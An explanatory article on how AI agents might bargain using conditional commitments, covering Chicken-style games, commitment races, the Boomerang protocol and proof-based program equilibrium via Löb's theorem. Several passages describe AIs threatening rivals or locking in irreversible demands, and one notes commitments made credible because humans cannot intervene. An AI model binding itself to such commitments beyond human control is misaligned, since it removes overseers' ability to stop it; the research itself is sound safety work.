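# Conditional commitments in AI bargaining: demands and concessions that depend on proofs about the other side's program

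## What is a conditional commitment, and why would AI agents bargain with one?

A conditional commitment is a binding policy whose action depends on what the other side has committed to or how it makes decisions. "I will pay for half the fence if you pay for the other half" is a simple case, if something holds the speaker to it. The idea comes from the study of bargaining in economics and international relations. AI safety researchers have taken it up because AI agents may negotiate with one another over large stakes, and because one program may be able to inspect another's bargaining procedure and act on what it finds.

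In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for every kind of effort to settle who gets contested resources, whether the parties are opponents in a lawsuit, trading algorithms or countries with rival AI projects. AIs might bargain over how to allocate computing power, for instance, or over the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave.

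### The bargaining problem

Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, have 100 units to divide. Each makes a demand, which is the share it insists on. If the demands add up to 100 or less, they are compatible and each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise they are incompatible and the agents fight, which leaves each at −50. This pair of payoffs is the conflict outcome. For example, if Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 40, both get their shares. If both demand 60, both end at −50, and their combined payoff is 200 units lower than under any deal that divides the full 100.

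Demands of 50 and 40 would avoid a fight but leave 10 units unclaimed, which either agent could take without hurting the other. When the demands add up to exactly 100, any gain for Alice is a loss for Bob. Economists call such outcomes Pareto-efficient, and the set of all of them the Pareto frontier. In this example, the frontier runs from Alice taking everything to Bob taking everything. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which agents have different preferences over Pareto-efficient outcomes.

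Bargaining differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of failed cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players solve the problem if they can hold each other to cooperation. DiGiovanni pointed out in an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that such solutions need not carry over to bargaining, because bargainers may insist on different efficient outcomes. For example, Alice and Bob can agree that fighting is a waste and still disagree about whether Alice should get 50 or 70.

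Careful reasoning doesn't obviously settle the matter either. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why. Suppose Alice insists on 70. Bob knows that she would rather have 40, or even nothing, than −50, so he has little reason to believe her. But she knows the same about him. Whatever the division, at least one of them would have retreated from it if pressed, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. He looked for the answer in tactics, above all in giving up one's own freedom to retreat.

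### From commitments to conditional commitments

Schelling described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves nothing if the seller knows how much the buyer values the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

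The bet is a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses that word for an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, or doesn't believe in it, the bet limits the buyer's options without influencing the seller.

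The buyer has fixed one price, whatever the seller does. The equivalent in the division of the 100 units is a rigid demand, such as "60, whatever Bob does or is". Schelling also found situations in which fixing a single action is not enough. In one of his games, a player called North is about to abandon a status quo that suits the other player, East. Fixing its own action in advance doesn't help East, because North's best reply is still to abandon the status quo. East needs to commit to a rule that prescribes one action if North stays put and a different, mutually damaging action if North moves. Schelling called this committing oneself to a "conditional choice". He used the phrase "conditional commitment" for a case in which East must threaten to punish one of North's actions and also promise not to exploit the other.

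*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) traces the later history of the idea from this passage. It also uses an example of two people planning a holiday to show why the idea needs some care. Suppose the first person's rule is "I go if you go, and otherwise I stay", and the second person's is "I go if you stay, and I stay if you go". No pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both people instead adopt the first rule, both going and both staying satisfy the rules, and the rules alone do not determine which happens. Conditions on the other side's *action* can therefore be circular. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed an alternative in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and chooses an action based on it. Each program's text is fixed before either one acts, so the condition at least refers to something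 definite.

People make conditional commitments, though mostly with the help of institutions. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. They judge that a party acting alone finds a conditional commitment much harder to construct than an unconditional one, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. But a conditional commitment can be worth the extra effort. For example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who could commit to cooperating if and only if the other player cooperates would give that player a reason to cooperate, which no fixed action can do.

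### What counts as a program

A program is the procedure an agent has committed to use for bargaining, and it takes information about the other agent's program as input. In the mathematical work, "program" usually means source code, but the concept is broader. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts software, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, as long as each side can see the inner workings of the other's.

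An AI could have a program in this sense without rewriting itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, mentions in its 2026 research agenda that an AI could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit, or hand the negotiation to a successor agent locked into a particular demand. Dafoe and colleagues add smart contracts, which are agreements that run automatically as code, and trusted hardware. People have long delegated in this way too. Schelling noted that a negotiator can commit more firmly by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, if the other party can see the instructions and that they are hard to change.

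A program may also carry out some of the strategic reasoning itself. In DiGiovanni's model, it can respond to factors such as whether third parties are watching or whether the other program is unconditionally committed to certain demands.

### Alice's program

DiGiovanni offers a very simplified program for Alice as an illustration. Alice looks for a proof that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them. If she finds one, she demands all 100 units. Otherwise, she accepts no less than 50 and fights if they disagree.

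The second branch sets the least she will accept but doesn't quite specify what she asks for. The simplest reading of "no less than 50" is that she demands 50, though it would also fit an opening demand of 70 that she is willing to lower. Either way, she will not accept less than half to avoid a fight, even though 40 units, or none, would leave her better off than −50. She needs the commitment because without it, Bob could expect her to give in rather than fight.

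Without conditional commitments, Alice would have two cruder policies. She could make a rigid demand for 60, which requires no knowledge of Bob. She gets 60 if he is content with 40 or less, but the demand leads to conflict if he has committed to demanding more. Or she could adopt a conceding policy, where she waits to see what Bob commits to and accepts whatever is left. This avoids conflict, but if Bob knows her policy, he has an incentive to demand 100 and leave her with nothing.

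A conditional commitment is attractive because it lets Alice fit her demand to the Bob she is facing. She presses hard only when she can prove that pressing will work, and a floor still protects her when she cannot. Her program takes all 100 from a Bob who provably concedes, but she is not safe, because it ends in a fight with a Bob who rigidly demands 60. The program is also not especially fair, since its first branch checks whether she can take everything.

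### Before and after the programs are known

DiGiovanni's model also covers how Alice comes to have her program. It splits the interaction at a time T, the first time both agents know which single program the other has committed to. A revised version of the essay makes clear that T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so nobody needs to impose it as a deadline.

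The bargaining phase begins after T. The agents credibly report their demands and their fallback policies, which are what they would do if bargaining failed, such as walking away or starting a conflict. The phase ends when they either agree on compatible demands and split the resource, or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their fallback policies. In the running example, the fallback is always to fight. The programs already determine how each agent behaves in this phase, so most of the interesting choices are made earlier.

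Before T, an agent can do any of the following at each moment:

- **Commit.** The agent binds itself to some constraint on the program it will use, makes the constraint verifiable and tries to tell the other side, possibly with a delay. The constraint may be partial, such as "never accept less than 50". It may also be indirect, as when Alice delegates her remaining decisions to a successor or resolves to follow a particular theory of rational choice.
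- **Open or close information channels.** Through a channel, such as a server that both sides trust, an agent learns whether the other has made a credible commitment. An agent may deliberately close its channel, because a rival who cannot influence it has less to gain from committing to a high demand.
- **Prepare.** This covers everything else, including thinking through more strategies and building new abilities. An agent might develop better interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what goes on inside an AI model, so that others can check its commitments.

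Alice might, for instance, first commit only to her floor of 50. She could then work out how to prove things about programs like Bob's, and adopt the full program once she can make it credible. The early partial commitment may influence Bob's choice while letting her keep learning. Bob can do the same, and neither knows for certain what the other is doing in the meantime.

### What the model takes for granted

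DiGiovanni states several simplifying assumptions. All commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information (relevant facts, such as its own strength, that the other side does not know). Only two agents interact at a time, so the model does not explicitly represent the value of a reputation with others. The model also leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop the AIs, including whether to train them to be cooperative.

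Perfect credibility is a strong assumption. DiGiovanni grants that real agents will have private information and will make commitments that others only partly believe. He expects that this would not qualitatively change what the model implies about the most promising ways to reduce conflict, but he does not argue for this.

He does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility or share a theory of rational choice. They need not commit at the same moment or all at once, and their abilities may change along the way. The model also leaves open whether one agent can force the other to verify its commitments. Nor does it require that the agents can read each other's source code or commit to complicated patterns of behaviour. Alice's program, which needs a proof about Bob's, therefore demands more of the agents than the model requires. Less capable agents might have to condition on something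 cruder.

The omission that matters most to DiGiovanni is the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. Standard game theory predicts that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's actual strategy. In his model, Alice can be wrong about Bob until time T. She picks the program that looks best given her beliefs, and if they are wrong, her program can clash with Bob's even though each seemed sensible to its owner.

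### Why software might bind itself where people cannot

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments of the kind he described. Most methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. Even the house buyer's bet can fail, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

Some features of software could help AI agents make conditional commitments. Other agents can, at least in theory, read an agent's code. If they can't, they may still be able to run it many times on different inputs and observe what it does, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. Hammond and colleagues give another example: an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information that someone reveals to it, whereas people cannot reliably forget at will. The economics paper *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) puts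 the ability to condition play on each other's source code first in its list of possible differences between AI agents and human players.

How much of this will work in practice is an open question. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that mutual transparency of code had yet to find practical applications. *Conditional Recall* (2025) identifies two problems with commitments made through code. The other party may be unable to inspect all of the code, and someone may modify it after the inspection. If Bob changes his program after Alice proves something about it, her proof may not apply to the new version.

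Credible commitments would also bring a danger. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them over to machines. Their historical example is Perimeter, the automated system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Automating this conditional commitment made it a convincing deterrent, but also left little chance of stopping the system once something had triggered it.

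## What happens when agents make rigid demands or yield to whoever commits first?

Suppose Bob has offered Alice an even split, so she can have 50 units for certain. She could instead bind herself to a rigid demand for all 100. If Bob yields, she gets everything, and if he refuses, each gets −50. If Bob yields with probability *p*, her demand is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 2/3.

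A smaller demand is worth making only if Bob is more likely to yield to it. Demanding 60 beats the sure 50 only if Bob yields with probability above 10/11, because Alice risks the same conflict to gain just 10 units. If Bob is as likely to yield to a large demand as to a small one, then Alice might as well demand everything if she makes a rigid demand at all.

### When both agents choose

Bob can reason in the same way, and then Alice no longer has a sure 50 to fall back on. Say each agent picks a policy without seeing the other's choice. The hard policy is a rigid demand for 100. The soft policy asks for an even split but gives way to a hard opponent. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

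| | Bob is hard | Bob is soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is hard** | −50, −50 | 100, 0 |
| **Alice is soft** | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. It has two equilibria in which one agent is hard and the other soft. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it is hard, and the game doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

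There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random between the hard and soft policies. If Bob is hard with probability *h*, the hard policy earns Alice 100(1 − *h*) − 50*h* on average, and the soft policy earns her 50(1 − *h*). These payoffs are equal when *h* is 1/2. The same calculation applies to Bob, so each agent is hard half the time. They fight a quarter of the time, and each expects 25, half of what two soft agents would get.

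Agents would choose the hard policy less often if conflict were more destructive. If fighting left each agent at −200, each would choose the hard policy 20% of the time, they would fight 4% of the time, and each would expect 40. These figures assume that each agent knows how likely the other is to be hard. Suppose instead that fighting leaves each at −50, and that Alice and Bob each believe there is a 70% chance that the other is soft. Each then expects 55 from the hard policy and 35 from the soft one, so both choose the hard policy and conflict is certain. DiGiovanni's model allows for such errors.

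### Committing first, and being known to yield

If Alice can commit before Bob does and show him that she has, she doesn't need to guess. Once Bob sees her rigid demand for 100, he can either yield and get nothing or fight and end at −50. If he cares only about his payoff in this one encounter, he yields. This first-mover advantage gives Alice the whole resource.

A reputation for yielding like this invites more demands for 100, so Bob could gain by resisting if he expects further encounters. Fighting the first opponent leaves him 50 worse off than yielding. If the next opponent hears about the fight and therefore accepts an even split instead of demanding everything, Bob recovers the loss, and another even split after that puts him ahead. He doesn't have to fight every time, since refusing unfair demands with some probability can be enough to make them unprofitable. Resisting doesn't bring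 this benefit in a single high-stakes encounter, because there are no later opponents to deter.

### What economic models of commitment predict

So far, a demand has always been binding once made, but economists have mostly studied commitments that can fail. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models Schelling's ideas formally. Both players announce demands. If the demands clash, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. They fail to agree if neither backs down.

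*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that in Crawford's model, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement when backing down is unlikely to have a high cost. If Bob will probably be able to back down, Alice has reason to make an aggressive demand, and the same is true for Bob if Alice will probably be able to.

In 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied players who pay a small cost to attempt a commitment. They repeatedly ruled out strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. When attempts never fail, three outcomes survive: one player takes the whole surplus, the other player takes it, or conflict is highly likely. When attempts succeed only with some probability *q*, the single surviving outcome has conflict with probability *q*². According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the lesson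 is that mutual aggression may be unavoidable if players can attempt commitments only before negotiating and the attempts may fail.

A simplified version of the running example shows why. Each agent can try to commit to demanding 100, and succeeds with probability *q*. If only one commits, the other accepts what is left. If neither commits, they split evenly, and if both do, each gets −50. If Bob doesn't try, Alice gains by trying. If he does, a successful attempt gets her 100 instead of 50 when his fails, but −50 instead of 0 when his succeeds. The possible gain and loss are both 50, so she should try whenever Bob's attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed. If conflict left both agents with 0 instead of −50, she would have nothing to lose and should always try.

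When attempts to commit succeed 40% of the time, both agents try. They end up fighting 16% of the time, and each expects 34 units, compared with 50 if neither had tried. Making commitments less reliable can make them more tempting, so it doesn't necessarily make them safe. Above 50%, the agents are back in a game of Chicken, where each wants to commit only if the other doesn't.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) extends the analysis to three or more players. Before each round, every player can declare a minimum share, and each declaration has the same independent chance of becoming binding for that round. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make maximally aggressive commitments, each hoping that everyone else's will fail. When that doesn't happen, agreement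 is delayed, which hurts the players because they are impatient. If commitments are unlikely to bind, every equilibrium considered in the paper involves some delay, and the problem gets worse as the number of players grows.

Requiring the consent of all but one player removes the delay completely. The proposer can then leave out whoever demands the most, so the players compete to ask for less. Alice and Bob can't use this solution by themselves, because a deal between two parties needs both.

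Commitments may also wear off over time. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), negotiators commit to incompatible offers, then wait until one commitment decays and they agree. Faster decay leads to more equal terms. If an AI could lock in a demand permanently, waiting for it to decay would no longer help.

Dutta's later model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) gives more reason for optimism. Two players announce demands. If these clash, each either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Accepting carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they lose time and start again. Unlike in Crawford's model, both players know the penalties from the start.

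Extreme divisions cannot last in this model. Suppose Alice is about to take all 100 units and Bob asks for 1. Alice would rather give up 1 unit and accept a small penalty than wait another round. Bob has no reason to back down, because he would get nothing and still incur a penalty. Alice's extreme demand therefore strengthens Bob's commitment, so he can always get something.

Dutta also derives how the penalties affect the division. Two equally patient players who are familiar enough with each other to avoid pointless delay agree immediately. If each player's penalty is one unit for every unit conceded, Alice's share can be anywhere between a third and two thirds of the total. With a penalty of ten units for every unit conceded, the range narrows to about 48–52%. If Alice's penalty is twenty and Bob's is ten, she gets about 65–68%. She gets a better deal because it is harder for her to retreat,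 as Schelling argued. Less familiar players may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds, but there is a limit to how long this can last.

These results depend on players being able to back down, but with a penalty for doing so. If neither player can concede, Dutta's model becomes a repeated demand game with a vast range of equilibria, including permanent disagreement. A perfectly binding software commitment looks more like this case.

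People seem to handle commitment better than much of the theory suggests. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first visibly and irrevocably commit to a minimum share. Responders committed to about half or slightly more, whereas a purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer could get only 2 by refusing.

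In another version, both people could commit at the same time, so their commitments could clash. Responders' commitments clustered even more tightly around the even split, and proposers also committed to half. By the late rounds, people wasted almost nothing in either version with commitment, but they still lost a significant amount to rejected offers in the version without it. Chlaß and Miettinen found that reciprocity and a concern for equality of opportunity were consistent with the results. AI agents may lack these motives, and they may face disputes with no division as obvious as half of 12 euros.

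### The commitment races problem

In most of these models, the rules determine when players can commit. If agents can choose when to commit, they may compete to be first. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger for AI in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) and noted that people had been thinking about versions of it since at least 2009.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose, even if someone created it maliciously. He describes them as both "bullies" and "cowards" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will give in to a credible threat unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

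Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what an agent knows when it chooses, not to clock time. If Bob learns of Alice's commitment while he is still deciding, he will adapt to it, no matter when she made it, but he can't adapt if he has already committed. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other. An agent might even adopt an updateless decision theory early on, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once.

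Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may make a disastrous commitment before it is wise enough to see the problem, because it must weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the benefits of influencing others sooner. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or to let the available reward grow. The players do best as a group if they continue, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents in a commitment race would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

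Defensive commitments can be dangerous too. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to resisting and heavily punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying using different formulas for a fair deal. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over disagreement. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both formulas give Alice and Bob a 50–50 split because their positions are symmetrical, but the results can differ when the parties' positions differ. When the two AIs meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up in a war neither intended.

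Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that AIs will avoid destructive fights and surrender to threats, even though both are fairly rare among people today. An AI may be able to make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and others may find that commitment easier to believe than a human's. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain AIs less, particularly if they don't expect to live among other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. And even people fight and threaten each other, especially where no authority can stop them.

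Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he isn't certain the problem is big. The argument is strongest for agents that fit his definition of consequentialists. If most other agents are likely to fight back, committing early to a high demand is a much worse bet. But an agent that has to choose in ignorance may misjudge how many will fight back.

### When neither commitment arrives in time

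Agents can also clash because verifying a commitment takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Both do so before either can verify what the other has done. In the running example, both end at −50, although either would have accepted 40 if it had seen the other's commitment in time.

The race makes this outcome more likely. Suppose first that if Alice waits, they will split evenly unless Bob has already locked in a demand for 60, in which case she will take the remaining 40. Locking in 60 now is worthwhile for her only if the chance of Bob doing so during the gap is below 10%. Now suppose that Bob is sure to lock in 60 eventually unless she gets there first. Waiting can earn her only 40, so she will lock in her demand even if the chance of a clash is as high as 18%, nearly double the risk she would accept in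 the first case.

Two AIs might avoid conflict with a simple conditional commitment, in which each demands 60 but withdraws its demand if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents might reject this because if Bob knows Alice will withdraw her demand, he has an incentive to make a high one, just as he would if her policy were to concede. Alice may therefore keep her demand unconditional, even though this occasionally leads to a fight that neither side wants.

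### A mandatory delay

The proposed Boomerang protocol would give agents time to undo commitments made in ignorance. It needs a shared system for publishing commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that can record when each one arrived. Each commitment's owner can withdraw it during a fixed period. Before the period ends, the owner submits a scrambled final decision that others can check later but can't read yet. The decision can depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent's period ends earlier.

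Suppose Alice publishes a demand for 60 one second into the race, and Bob does the same a second later because he hasn't yet seen hers. During the one-minute tentative period, both can see that Alice was first. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her demand", but Alice's decision cannot depend on his. She keeps her demand and he withdraws, so they divide the units 60–40 and avoid a fight. An optional further rule lets the earlier agent condition its decision on the later one's, which would help them replace a hasty result with one both prefer.

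The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, so agents now race to commit in the opening moments. Its rules allow Alice to demand 100 in the first second. Bob might also refuse to withdraw, either because he hopes Alice will back down or because he wants future opponents to think he is ruthless.

Getting agents to adopt the protocol is probably the greatest difficulty. The protocol has to forbid immediately binding commitments, but an agent that can make them elsewhere may prefer to do so. Agents that already have an advantage in making commitments would have especially good reason to oppose the rules. Someone could also get around the waiting period by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable proxy to submit it. Others might then believe the commitment before the system makes it final.

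### Committing before looking

Alice might instead try to remove Bob's reason for hurrying. DiGiovanni's model allows her to close her information channel until she can commit to the program she wants. But Bob might do the same, and they could then commit to incompatible programs without seeing each other's.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people, could manage this risk. In the essay, agents learn about each other's commitments by simulating each other. An agent could think at length, commit and only then simulate its rival, so the rival would gain nothing by committing earlier. The agent would also have to use little enough computation that others could still simulate it, but this limit isn't presented as urgent.

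Agents that commit without looking may still make demands that add up to more than the whole. The essay therefore replaces all-out conflict with graduated penalties. In its example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each side's commitment destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty triggers a further one, until both sides are left with 47%. They lose six points in total because their claims overlapped by two. If both sides claimed 60% under an equivalent rule, each would end up with 20%, a poor result but much better than −50.

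The extra half-point penalty discourages gambling. Without it, one side could claim 70% in case the other had asked for only 30%. If that guess were wrong, the remaining penalty would only cut its share back to 49%, so it would lose nothing by trying. The scheme still relies on the two sides guessing roughly the same dividing line. The essay predicts that superintelligences will do this well because they will understand each other's biases, but it doesn't prove this.

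In an update a day after publication, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced before it had committed. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Alice adds an exception to her commitment, under which she yields to any opponent that locked in a rigid demand before it could know about the exception. This seems to have no downside for her, because it avoids a fight with such opponents and can't have encouraged them to make their demands. But if other agents add the same exception, an agent that blindly locks in a rigid demand can win, and the race to commit first may return. The author still defended a narrower claim, that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, graduated penalties could keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

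## How can one program act on a proof about another?

Alice's program demands all 100 units if it finds a proof that Bob's program would accept. If Bob's program ignores hers, finding such a proof mostly requires reading his code. But Bob's program may also search for proofs about Alice's. Each program's action then depends on what the other can prove, and it isn't obvious that any proof exists.

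Researchers have worked out the logic mainly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one thing to prove: that the other program will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with Alice's listed first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

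A player always gets one unit more by defecting, so if Alice and Bob choose their actions directly, both defect and each gets 1. In a program game, each instead submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects.

### Cooperating only with a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a very short program for this game. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. It builds on an idea Tennenholtz took from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that other programs can read. Comparing two files doesn't require predicting what the other program will do, so the circularity never arises.

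If Alice and Bob both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe a program they call CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. They credit the idea to the economist R. Preston McAfee, who wrote about it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, who published a version in 1988.

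That makes the program brittle. If Bob adds a comment to his copy that doesn't change what the program does, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. The same happens if Alice writes hers in Python and Bob writes his in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two AI developers who hadn't agreed on an exact text would get no benefit from the program, even if both wanted to cooperate and had the same idea for how to do it.

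Alice could give her program a list of acceptable program texts, but then she would have to do all the reasoning about other programs in advance. The economist Mikio Nakayama defined a "kinship-recognizing program" that cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies, but this still depends on the programs being similar. Running the other program to see what it does would be more flexible, but two programs that simply run each other never finish.

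### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot has no limit on the length of the proof, so an unsuccessful search would go on forever, and no computer could run the program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that searches only for proofs of at most *k* characters. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and it is now often called DupocBot.

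A proof here is a series of lines in a formal system with fixed axioms and rules. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check the proof. The usual choice of system is Peano Arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. Every program has a numerical code, so a claim about what a program will output can be expressed as a claim about numbers. Proofs have codes too, so the system can also express claims about what is provable.

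DupocBot goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a valid proof that the other program cooperates with DupocBot. The search always ends because there are finitely many strings.

CooperateBot ignores its input and always cooperates. The proof of this is short, so DupocBot finds it and cooperates if its budget is large enough to fit the proof. With a budget of ten characters, DupocBot would find no proof and defect. DefectBot always defects, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation, and it defects too.

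The outcome is harder to predict when Alice and Bob both submit DupocBot. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that Alice's program cooperates would apparently have to show that Bob's program finds a proof, which would have to show that Alice's program finds a proof, and so on without end, so it could not fit within any finite budget. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several presentations, what the programs would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and the programs would defect.

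In fact, both programs cooperate if their budgets are large enough. The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let *S* be a proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and let □P be the claim that *S* proves P. By Löb's theorem, if *S* proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then *S* proves P.

The theorem implies that *S* can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts *S* believes □P → P for every P, so one might expect *S* to prove it for every P as well. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that *S* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *S* is consistent. If *S* could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

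The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- **Necessitation.** If *S* proves X, then *S* also proves □X. A proof is a finite object, so *S* can verify it step by step.
- **Distribution.** *S* proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Anyone with a proof of "if X then Y" and a proof of X can join them to get a proof of Y.
- **Inner necessitation.** *S* proves □X → □□X. This is the reasoning behind necessitation, carried out within *S*.

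It also uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, which *S* proves to be equivalent to □Ψ → P. In words, Ψ is "If this sentence is provable, then P." A sentence can refer to itself by containing instructions for building itself, though it can't contain a complete copy of itself. One way to write such a sentence is to start with the template "If filling the blank in ___ with its own text gives a provable sentence, then P" and put the text of the whole template into the blank. Following the instructions in the resulting sentence produces that same sentence. Logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma. Programs can refer to their own source code in much the same way.

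Now assume that *S* proves □P → P. Then *S* proves each of these lines:

1. Ψ → (□Ψ → P), which is half of the equivalence that defines Ψ.
2. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), by distribution from line 2.
4. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), by distribution again.
5. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by inner necessitation.
6. □Ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □Ψ → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
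8. Ψ, because line 7 is exactly what Ψ is equivalent to.
9. □Ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument first uses the assumption about P at line 7. The earlier lines establish only that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of P, and this holds for any P. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs with a single step.

Even so, Ψ is hard to connect to anything the two programs are doing. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a more illuminating derivation exists, in which an entire proof refers to itself: "This is a proof of P, so P is provable, so by assumption P is true." They left this as an open problem.

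### Why two proof-based programs cooperate

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a version of FairBot, possibly with different code. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. Alice's program cooperates if B is provable, and Bob's cooperates if A is provable. *S* can prove both facts, □B → A and □A → B, from the source code.

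Now let P be "A and B", the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, then A and B are each provable, so each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. This argument also works inside *S*, so *S* proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, *S* then proves P, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The argument needs only the claim that the programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they will, which follows from how they work. It doesn't assume that they will cooperate. Each program acts on finding a proof of cooperation, not on failing to find one. This is why they cooperate, even though, as Barasz and colleagues remark, mutual defection might seem just as consistent with the code.

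The programs' texts don't have to match either, which removes the main weakness of copy-matching. Two versions of FairBot cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common to carry out the argument.

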